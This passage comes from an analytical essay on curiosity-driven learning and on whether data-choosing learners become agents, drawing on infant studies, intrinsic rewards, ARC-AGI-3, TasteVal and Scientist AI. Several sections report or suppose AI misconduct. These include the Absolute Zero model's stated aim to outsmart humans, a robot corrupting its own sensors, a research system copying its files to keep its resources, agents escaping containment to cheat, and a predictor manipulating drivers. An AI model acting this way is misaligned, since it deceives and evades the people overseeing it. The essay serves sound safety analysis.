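Researchers often compare such rules by imagining a screen of random noise. Suppose a square on the screen turns black or white at random every second. Each result carries about 1 bit of surprise, however long the learner watches, so a learner that seeks surprise may keep watching forever. Expected information gain soon falls close to zero. A learner that starts with no idea how often the square is black expects to gain about 0.28 bits of information about that frequency from the first observation, but only about 0.007 bits from the next one after 100 observations. Learning progress is zero on average, because the learner's predictions are wrong half the time both at the start and at the end.

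| What the learner watches | Surprise | Expected information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank screen | none | none | none |
| Random noise | stays high | falls to almost nothing | none, apart from luck |
| A pattern it is starting to master | falls | high at first, then falls | high, then falls |
| A pattern far beyond it | stays high | may be high | none yet |

The two better rules, expected information gain and learning progress, also have problems. Calculating expected information gain requires considering every possible answer and how each would change the learner's beliefs, which is rarely practical outside simple problems. Learning progress is easy to calculate, but chance variation can look like progress. If a learner makes 20 random guesses and then 20 more, its success rate will often change by 15 percentage points or more. A learner following this rule would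 also abandon problems where progress comes late, like the programming puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

### What infants and adults attend to

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, measured how surprise affects attention in infants aged seven and eight months. In the first experiment, 42 infants watched boxes that repeatedly opened to show either a toy or nothing. The toy's chance of appearing differed between boxes. Each trial ended when an eye tracker recorded that the infant had looked away for more than a second.

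A simple statistical model estimated how surprising each event should be, given what the infant had already seen. If the toy had appeared four times in a row, the model gave it a 5/6 chance of appearing again. Another appearance would have a surprise of 0.26 bits, and an empty box 2.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits (a probability of 42%).

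The effect in this experiment was small and only just statistically significant. It was considerably larger in a second experiment, where 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar preferences for medium complexity in children and adults.

A preference for moderate surprise keeps infants from attending to some kinds of noise, but not all. A screen with hundreds of flickering squares would be far too surprising to hold their attention. But a box that contains a toy half the time, at random, gives about 1 bit of surprise at every opening, which is close to the level the infants liked best. Once an infant knows the odds, the box has nothing more to teach. Kidd's experiments therefore do not show that infants seek learning progress, and Kidd and colleagues left open whether the preference improves learning.

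Surprise can be a good guide when it signals a gap in what the learner understands. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, studied 110 infants aged 11 months. Some saw a toy appear to pass through a solid wall or go over the edge of a shelf without falling. Others saw almost identical events that were possible. Infants who saw an impossible event learned more effectively about the toy involved and explored it more. They also explored it in ways that suited the event, tending to bang a toy that had passed through a wall and drop one that had floated.

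The infants seem to have been testing hypotheses, but they may only have been trying to make the strange event happen again. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, developmental psychologists still disagree about whether infants look longer at such events because the events are impossible or because they look different. A purely visual explanation is less likely here because the events were closely matched and the infants' actions differed.

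A learner cannot be guided by surprise alone, though. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that children who always attended to the most surprising thing could get stuck on something random, such as the pattern of raindrops.

Adults partly fall into this trap of choosing unpredictable observations over informative ones. In a game from *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014), players uncovered squares on a grid to find three hidden ships. They started with a possible bonus of $5 and lost 20 cents for each square they uncovered and $2 for each mistake in the final map. Where two ships touched, the squares along the join gave a false reading half the time, so those readings were hard to predict but not very informative.

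Expected information gain best matched the choices of only nine of the 43 players. Another 27 chose squares whose contents they could not predict. Of these, 11 were drawn even to unpredictability that came only from false readings, while the other 16 seemed to ignore the risk of false readings. The remaining seven players mostly looked for squares likely to contain a ship, and they earned the least.

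The best evidence that people use learning progress comes from *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, by Ten, Kaushik, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2021). They gave 382 adults four guessing games about which foods different monsters like. Three games followed rules of increasing difficulty. The fourth had random answers, so, like a noise screen, it offered nothing to learn. After trying all four, participants chose which game to play on each of 250 turns.

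Ten and colleagues compared several formulas for predicting these choices. The best ones used both how often a participant was getting a game right and how much that had recently changed, a measure of learning progress. However, not everyone avoided the random game. Participants who expected a test tended to spend more time on that game than those who could play as they liked, presumably because they took their poor results as a reason to practise. People seem to use learning progress along with other cues, such as difficulty, and their goals affect how they use them.

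### Curiosity as a reward for machines

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a learning system should reward itself for reaching situations its model of the world predicted badly. He saw that such a system would be attracted to noise, and in a second paper that year he proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. In 1995 he and two colleagues used information gain as the reward. All three rules were published decades before computers were powerful enough to test them on complicated games.

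A score that a system gives itself in this way is called an intrinsic reward. Engineers usually add it to the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where β sets how much curiosity counts. Intrinsic reward helps most when task rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. A system that presses buttons at random almost never gets there, so it has no success to learn from. DeepMind's DQN, which played many other Atari games well, scored zero.

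In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare and colleagues (2016) gave the game-playing system DQN a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus was roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is an estimate of how often the system had been in a similar situation, so the bonus for the hundredth visit was about a tenth of the bonus for the first. After 50 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system had visited 15 rooms, compared with two without the bonus.

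Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used prediction error. To avoid noise, their system predicted only those features of the picture that were related to its own actions, so leaves moving in the wind would not count. With no reward from the game at all, it learned to get through about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

That solution fails if the learner can produce the noise itself. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the learner a button that changed the channel at random. The learner then took much longer to find the goal.

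In another 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, which changed what the system had to predict. A fixed network with random parameters turned each picture into a set of numbers, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. Its predictions were bad for unfamiliar pictures and good for familiar ones, even when the game moved between them at random. The method scored about 8,150 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with a human average of about 4,750.

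Go-Explore, a later system by Ecoffet and colleagues, did much better, averaging more than 43,000 points. It kept a list of the situations it had reached, went back to a promising one and explored from there. A counter and a list can evidently make exploration far more effective without anything like a child's curiosity. In all these systems, the engineers chose the formula for curiosity, and the learner could not change it.

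### Systems that write their own problems

A curious game player chooses where to go but not what game to play. Some newer systems also write the problems they practise on.

AlphaProof, the theorem-proving program that Silver and Sutton use as an example, practised on variants of the hardest problems it faced at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model wrote a very large number of variants of each problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations. AlphaProof practised on them for up to three days, then used what it had learned to attempt the original problem. It solved three of the six Olympiad problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Another program solved a geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

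*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, also removed the original problem. One language model writes short programming problems and solves them. Each problem involves predicting a program's output, working out which input produced a given output, or writing a program that fits some examples. Running the code in Python determines the right answer.

The model's reward for writing a problem depends on how often it solves that problem in several attempts. If s is the share of successful attempts, the reward is

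1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore earns a reward of 0.875, while one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. Problems that it always or never solves earn nothing, for the same reason that a model learns nothing from them in DeepSeek's training method. The formula rewards difficulty rather than learning, so a program with random output could have earned a high reward. Zhao and colleagues prevented this by running each program more than once and discarding it if the output changed.

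After practising on problems it set itself, a model with seven billion parameters, already trained on a lot of code, gained an average of 10.2 percentage points across programming and mathematics tests. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best similar models that had practised on problems written by people. Larger models gained more. Another model trained this way produced some worrying reasoning, including a stated aim of outsmarting "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such systems still need oversight.

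Python can check programs but not answers to most questions in history or medicine. *R-Zero* (2025) trained a model without a checker. One copy of the model wrote mathematics problems that another copy could solve about half the time, and the majority answer from many attempts counted as correct. A model with four billion parameters gained about six and a half points in mathematics. However, as the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so the model was increasingly learning from its own wrong answers as if they were right.

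*SPICE* (2025) avoided this problem by giving the problem-writer documents that the solver could not see, so the answers came from text. This raised scores by about nine points in both mathematics and general reasoning, but it also made the system depend again on what people had written.

| System | What writes the practice problems | What decides whether an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | a language model, starting from a problem people chose | a proof checker |
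| Absolute Zero | the learner itself | Python |
| R-Zero | a second copy of the learner | a majority vote of the learner's answers |
| SPICE | the learner, using documents people wrote | the documents |

In every case, people chose the subject, the formula for a good problem, and the checker, so these systems set their own problems only within a narrow range. The results also don't show that the learner has to write the problems itself. Cai and colleagues' program provided some of the same benefit from outside by picking problems to match a student model's level.

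### The case for self-direction

Silver and Sutton expect self-generated experience to become much more important. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they propose agents that learn over months or years, act in the world as well as in conversation, and get rewards from measurable results. A person who judges a model's plan before anyone tries it can only reward ideas that already look good to her. Trying the plan can show that an idea she would have rejected works.

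They make a similar argument about reasoning. A system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits. To do better, it would have had to make predictions, test them and find that they failed. Present-day human thought presumably contains errors too, and more imitation of people will not remove them.

This is a good reason to run new experiments, whether the learner or someone else chooses them. Silver and Sutton themselves leave an important choice, the system's goal, to people. In their example, a user asks for help with fitness, and the system builds its reward from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback corrects the reward if it leads to the wrong behaviour.

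Hughes and colleagues make a broader claim in the title of their 2024 paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They define a system as open-ended for a particular observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Outputs are novel if they become harder to predict over time from what the observer knew at any fixed time, and learnable if the observer predicts them better after seeing more of the earlier ones. Random noise is neither, because it gets no harder to predict over time and studying it doesn't help. AlphaGo is open-ended for a human Go player, who finds its moves surprising but can learn from them.

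By this definition, a model trained once on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because an observer would eventually see everything it can do. Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence must keep making discoveries that are new to people, which is nearly true by definition. But the definition of open-endedness concerns what a system produces, not how it gets its data, so a passive model, a laboratory and a program that selects experiments could together be open-ended.

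Dupoux and colleagues propose the most detailed design. It divides learning into System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. System A can give System B a model of the world to plan with, and System A's prediction errors can serve as System B's intrinsic reward. System B can collect the data that System A lacks. A third part, System M, monitors signals such as uncertainty and error. It controls what the learner attends to, which rewards it uses, and when it switches between observing, acting and replaying memories.

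Dupoux and colleagues suggest fixing System M in advance, as evolution fixed infants' tendency to look at faces, and improving it across millions of simulated lifetimes rather than within one. People would still define success for those lifetimes and build the environments. They warn that a system guided by internal signals could pursue those signals in harmful ways, as animals do in addiction, and that more freedom to explore makes a system harder to control. They also think fully autonomous learning across many areas is probably decades away.

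### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, comes close to measuring the abilities that are missing according to these proposals. It consists of small puzzle games with no instructions. The player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the number people use on their first try, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

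The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. By early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan.

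The scores have continued to rise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard software, at 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with the software that preserves its reasoning.

Part of the earlier difficulty was with memory rather than curiosity. A player that forgets why it tried something will have trouble learning from the result. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

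People can also supply the method of exploration. Software by Zeng and colleagues makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% without it, although the model's parameters were the same. The comparison slightly overstates the software's benefit, because the researchers gave the model a second run, with more reasoning, on games where it scored below 80 and kept the better result.

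A much smaller system provides more direct evidence about intrinsic reward. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open model on a single graphics processor. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keeps files of what it has confirmed and ruled out. It scored 75.56% without training on the test games and without a learned policy for exploring.

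A system can therefore explore unfamiliar games well without a curiosity reward for them. Lampinen's network likewise learned to experiment without one. The scores show that this test required none of the missing parts in Dupoux's design, but they don't show that passive training would have been enough, since the strongest models may have practised exploring. The games also have a hidden goal that a designer chose, so the player has to discover a goal but never invent one.

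### Research experiments

Choosing experiments in research is a harder test, because each experiment can take hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting pretraining data. It separates choosing experiments from programming. The model under test describes an experiment, a second model writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the results and decides what to do next. The model under test can use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

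Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

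This is strong evidence that a current model can select queries better than experienced people, at least when the problem is fixed and feedback is quick. The advantage depends partly on having a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems and tested two older models. The models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though four problems were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while the older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

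Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, so a small improvement may be luck. The best human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

The models also improved on existing methods without inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 final submissions by how original they were. Neither these submissions nor about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs contained a major component new to the literature. The human experts did not invent anything by this standard either. Most of their submissions combined known methods, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to expect a new one.

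TasteVal does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. *TASTE*, a separate test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), comes closer. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. But the test rewards agreement with current researchers, so a model would lose points for recognising a good problem before they did.

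## Is a learner that chooses its data an agent?

The third premise of the argument from capability to agents is that a system that chooses its experiences well is an agent. The version of this premise that matters is that choosing well requires broad and lasting goals.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the best-known argument for something like this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information, such as a list of promising drug molecules, and people decide what to do with it. An agent AI acts by itself. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools in the market, and also argues that they will learn and reason better.

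### How choosing improves learning

Gwern argues that choices are useful at every level of a learning system. While it works on a question, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, a program can choose which examples to show the network next and how much to adjust it after each one. The program can also request data that is missing, such as more photographs of cats when the network has seen 99 of dogs and one of a cat. Another program can choose the network's design, such as its number of layers. A system can also act on an environment, as AlphaGo did when it played against itself and reached positions that were not in the human games it had trained on.

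These choices help because most data add little to what a learner has already learned. Some successes are also too rare to find by chance. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably not contain a successful grip, but a robot that repeats its best attempt with small changes can work towards one.

The experiments and theorems described so far support much of this, including the large savings that well-chosen queries can bring. But Gwern uses the word "choice" very broadly. The first kind of choice is attention, which almost every large language model uses to calculate how much weight each earlier word should have in predicting the next. A model in pretraining therefore makes a huge number of these choices with no influence over the text it receives. A program that tries 50 network designs and keeps the best one also chooses, but it can only start another training run. If these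 systems count as agents, an agent doesn't need a goal outside its own calculations.

The argument is stronger if a single learner makes all the choices together. A larger network may need different data, and different data may call for a different experiment, so separate programs that each improve one thing could miss the best combination. Gwern holds that a system can do more if it can model and control more of these choices. That is plausible, but most of the improvements Gwern lists were made one at a time, each judged by its own narrow measure of success. Gwern also acknowledges that such systems are harder to build, can need far more computation, and use some of their data to learn how to choose.

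### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act and only answer questions, so every policy open to a tool is open to an agent too. If T is the set of policies available to a tool, A is the larger set available to an agent, and J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, then

max J(π) over A ≥ max J(π) over T.

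The best option on a longer list cannot be worse than the best option on a shorter one.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible policies, and developers only get the policies that training produces. Gwern therefore also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act, and that it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploration to outweigh the losses.

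The first assumption can fail if an action is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful. Suppose each use of an action gains 1 point but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of also losing 100,000 points. On average, each use loses 9 points. An agent that tries the action 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the large loss. If it never sees the loss, it will learn to keep taking the action and, on average, do worse than a tool that cannot take it.

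The second assumption depends on how long the system will be in use. Suppose testing a new kind of measurement loses 200 points and has a one-in-ten chance of adding 1 point to every later answer. On average, the test gains more than it loses only if the system goes on to give more than 2,000 answers. Agents therefore have the clearest advantage where trials require few resources, mistakes show up quickly and the system runs for a long time, as in a simulated game. On a hospital ward, trials require many resources and some mistakes take years to appear.

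Even if both assumptions hold, the proof compares an agent with a tool whose advice nobody carries out. If a person or a short program runs the experiments the tool recommends, the two together can follow the same policy as the agent, though perhaps more slowly.

The proof also doesn't establish anything about goals. It concerns the number of available actions, and the same reasoning would show that a thermostat with extra buttons is at least as good as one without them. A system could have many actions available and still aim only to lower its error rate on one task.

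### Five learners on a scale

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: the range of actions a system can take, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing. So does a classifier that gives a particular category double weight, though one trained only to give accurate probabilities does not. Because slight goal-directedness is so easy to find, it is more informative to ask how far a system's aims and actions extend.

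The learners in this table all choose their own data. (An assay is a laboratory test, for example of whether a compound blocks a protein.)

| Learner | What it aims at | Over what span | Through which actions | Would it act to protect its ability to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-search program | the position of one boundary | about ten questions | naming a number | no |
| Rule that ranks examples for labelling | the examples a classifier is least sure of | one batch | reordering a list | no |
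| Telescope scheduler | the most valuable set of observations | a night or a season | pointing the telescope | only in ways its designers included |
| Laboratory robot that picks its next assay | which compounds work | days or weeks | running assays and using up supplies | slightly, by saving supplies |
| Research system with internet access | the answer to an open question | a month | running code, buying services, contacting people | quite possibly |

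If people stop answering the binary-search program's questions, it waits. The ranking rule considers only the next batch, and could keep listing inherently ambiguous examples until the labelling budget ran out.

The telescope scheduler plans ahead. It may delay observing a star that will be visible for months to observe a fading explosion tonight. It chooses actions for their expected effects, so it is an agent in a modest sense. But its model of the world contains only targets, weather and the time needed to turn the telescope. It has no information about the committee that could close the observatory, and it could run for ten years without doing anything to keep the observatory open.

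The laboratory robot uses up supplies as it works, so a robot that plans several weeks of assays has a reason to save a scarce chemical for later. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems that already form hypotheses, design and run experiments in automated laboratories, and use the results to start again. Such a robot could also score well by corrupting its own measurements. If its designers reward it for becoming more certain, it may earn more reward with a broken sensor that always gives the same clear reading than with a working one. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information in this way.

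The research system's project would end if it lost its account, computing budget or internet connection. Keeping them would help with almost any research question, and the system could try to do so, for example by asking for an extension or copying its files elsewhere. Whether it would take the more drastic steps depends on its training and on what people monitor.

A system with this much freedom is not necessarily good at choosing experiments. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

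In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments very well but could act only by describing them to a second model. Skill at choosing experiments and the range of actions available can evidently vary separately. This doesn't refute the premise, because the same model works as an agent in other settings, and the same abilities may help it both choose experiments and act as an agent.

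### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. In a later essay, which Gwern quotes, he distinguishes tools from agents. A tool calculates which action would most increase some quantity, then displays the result and the reasons for it. An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can leave the action out. A driver who dislikes the route Google Maps displays can ask for another, and the program has no motive to trick her into taking the first.

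Choosing data fits this scheme well. A program could calculate which experiments would be most informative and show a scientist the top ten, with the likely results of each. She would get most of the benefit of good query selection without the program running any experiments itself.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short essay, raises a problem with very capable tools. If a user asks such a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan should make good use of everything she owns, including the tool, so the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not do this, just as Google Maps does not give a route to Timbuktu when asked for one to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan does not limit what the plan contains.

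The objection holds for driving directions, because a route can contain only roads, but a plan to cure a disease can contain almost anything. The user still has to approve the plan, but Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that the tool's summary might leave out an important drawback. People also tend to check less as they come to trust a tool.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability need not belong to any single system. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many specialised systems, or services, each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can keep improving and eventually cover any task, although none has goals beyond its own job. One service could choose experiments, another could run them, and a third could train the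 next model on the results.

Drexler's model is an alternative to the single learner that controls every layer. How well it works depends on how much is lost when separate systems have to coordinate. In binary search, almost nothing is lost if one program picks the numbers and another learns from the answers. The loss may be larger in a research project where each surprising result changes which question is worth asking.

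The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that training a model to predict a fixed collection of data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into pretraining, and describes the rest as a light adapter that turned the pretrained model into a chatbot. He does not dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them.

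DeepSeek's results partly support Barak, since its model gained most of its knowledge in pretraining. But practice greatly improved the same model's mathematics while using little computation, so a stage of training can matter a great deal even when it uses little computation. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and developers have since used practice much more. If Barak is right, a learner can become highly capable without being an agent, but turning it into one then takes comparatively little extra work.

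### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to help with research without having goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain a set of data. The other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, and its training does not reward it for anything that happens after it answers.

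The theories also provide a way to choose experiments, by expected information gain. A system with explicit theories can calculate this as the average, over theories and possible results, of

log₂[P(result if the theory is true) / P(result)].

Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under one and a 10% chance under the other. The overall chance of a positive result is 50%, and the expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. If the chance were 50% under both theories, the gain would be zero. Under the 2025 proposal, a separate program would learn to suggest experiments with high expected information gain by practising on results that Scientist AI simulates. People would run the experiments after a safety check on the suggestions.

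Yoshua Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to develop such a system. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. In September, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

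LawZero also published a formal safety argument in July. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require developers to train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never to reward it for the effects of its answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would need many coordinated wrong answers, which random errors are very unlikely to produce. But nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice, and the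 case that both are small is informal. The paper leaves experimental tests of its assumptions to future work.

Bengio and his co-authors discuss the objection that a competitive system has to run experiments and adapt to the results. They reply that people, or separate code that people can inspect, can act while the predictor only supplies probabilities, including the probability that an action will cause harm. But they accept that their guarantee would not cover a predictor trained on its own interactions, with feedback from their effects. The robots and language models described earlier benefited from data generated by their own behavior, and Scientist AI would therefore have to do without much of that kind of data.

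The guarantee also does not cover agents that people build around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a current research direction. If the approach works, it will show that the learning part of a system need not be an agent, though the whole system, including the code that orders experiments, could still be one.

### Planning and open-ended pursuit

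Scoring one experiment at a time is not enough for a long project. Suppose a laboratory can either run a crude test that yields 0.1 bits of information every week, or spend three weeks building a detector that yields nothing until it is finished and 1 bit every week after that. A program that always picks the most informative next step will never build the detector. After ten weeks it will have gained 1 bit, while a program that planned ahead will have gained 7.

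Planning requires a goal, so a learner that is good at planning experiments over the long run has one. Money, electricity and permission to continue are useful for that goal because they make later experiments possible. This is most of the support for the stronger version of the third premise.

However, the goal can be quite limited. A program that looks only four weeks ahead will build the detector, since the detector yields 1 bit by the end of the fourth week and the crude test yields 0.4. The program need not value anything that happens in the fifth week, or any question except the one it is studying.

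A system's time limit matters less, though, than whether it can change the conditions of its own search, such as its budget, deadline and instruments, and the people who can stop it. A bounded information-seeker takes these as given and chooses among experiments, while a system in open-ended pursuit also tries to change them whenever that would help. A short time limit does not make such a system safe. The research system could break its rules within its month, because extra computing power obtained improperly in the first week would help in the fourth. The telescope scheduler could run for decades without doing anything comparable.

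The way people measure a program's success can encourage it to learn about the world or to change it. Suppose a program forecasts traffic and earns rewards for its accuracy over the next five years. It could improve its accuracy by learning more about traffic, or by sending every driver down the same road, which would make traffic easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in 2025 for any predictor that maximises its long-term accuracy. A program trained only on last year's traffic gains nothing by redirecting drivers, because its forecasts cannot change data that has already been recorded.

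A system given a bounded task may not respect the bounds. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had specified. Developers had built these systems to act, so the incidents are not evidence that choosing data produces such behaviour. But they make it harder to assume that a research system will treat its budget and permissions as fixed.

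Even a predictor that never acts could come under pressure towards open-ended behaviour. Under the safety argument for Scientist AI, developers may add the results of new experiments to the dataset for a later round of training, but they may not choose between versions of the predictor based on what their answers led to. A laboratory that kept whichever version had led to the most discoveries would break that rule. Over many rounds, it might select for predictors that are good at influencing what people do, even if nobody at the laboratory wanted one.

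## Does competition for capability produce agents whatever designers intend?

The fourth premise is that developers compete on capability, so they will build agents whatever they intend. This could mean at least three things:

- Designers who would rather build tools decide to build agents, because agents sell better or do more. They know what they are building.
- A developer offers a program that only predicts text, and users turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software.
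- Training a system for one purpose gives it goals, or habits of seeking information, that nobody asked for.

Each claim needs different evidence. If a company tried to sell only tools, lost customers and then started selling agents, that would show that competition changes designers' plans. Agents that outsiders built from a text-only model would show that users can turn a tool into an agent. Attributing agents to training would require evidence of agentic behaviour that appears without instructions and becomes more common as training goes on. If the behaviour also continued when it didn't help with the assigned task, that would suggest a drive separate from the task.

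### The cost of approving every step

Gwern's economic argument for agents is separate from the claim that they learn better. Users usually want something done, not advice on how to do it, and a person who must approve every step slows the work down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the size of the effect. If people account for a share h of the original time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

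1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. This can never exceed 1/h, however fast the machine is. If a person takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, for example, a better program can at most double the speed.

Suppose a programming task has 100 steps, and a person takes 30 seconds to check each one.

| Machine's time per step | Total time with approvals | Total time without approvals | Speed-up from removing approvals |
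|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 200 minutes | 150 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 9 seconds | 65 minutes | 15 minutes | 4.3 times |
| 0.9 seconds | 51.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 34 times |

The faster the machine, the more a company gains by removing human approvals. The reviewer's time also limits how many tasks she can supervise. In an eight-hour day, she can finish nine tasks if she spends 50 minutes checking each one, or 96 if she spends only five minutes reviewing each result.

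A company can therefore get most of this benefit and still have someone review the finished work. The calculation is a reason to use systems that take many steps between checks, but it does not imply that they need goals beyond the task. Removing human checks also saves a smaller share of the time when other parts of the work are slow. If an experiment takes 30 days and approving it takes one, removing the approval speeds up the project by about 3%.

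The calculation leaves out the benefit of having a person catch the machine's mistakes. Gwern argues that this benefit shrinks as machines improve, and gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first the human players improved on the programs' choices, but by about 2007 human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

### Agent products in 2025 and 2026

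The large developers said openly that they wanted to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects some of their statements from 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its developer conference around an "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that could learn a task from a single demonstration. According to the supplement, companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. But these statements are partly advertising, and the companies that made them were already keen to build agents.

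Changes to Claude Code are better evidence, because its developer started with tighter control. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. A typical run lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models were probably not the only cause.

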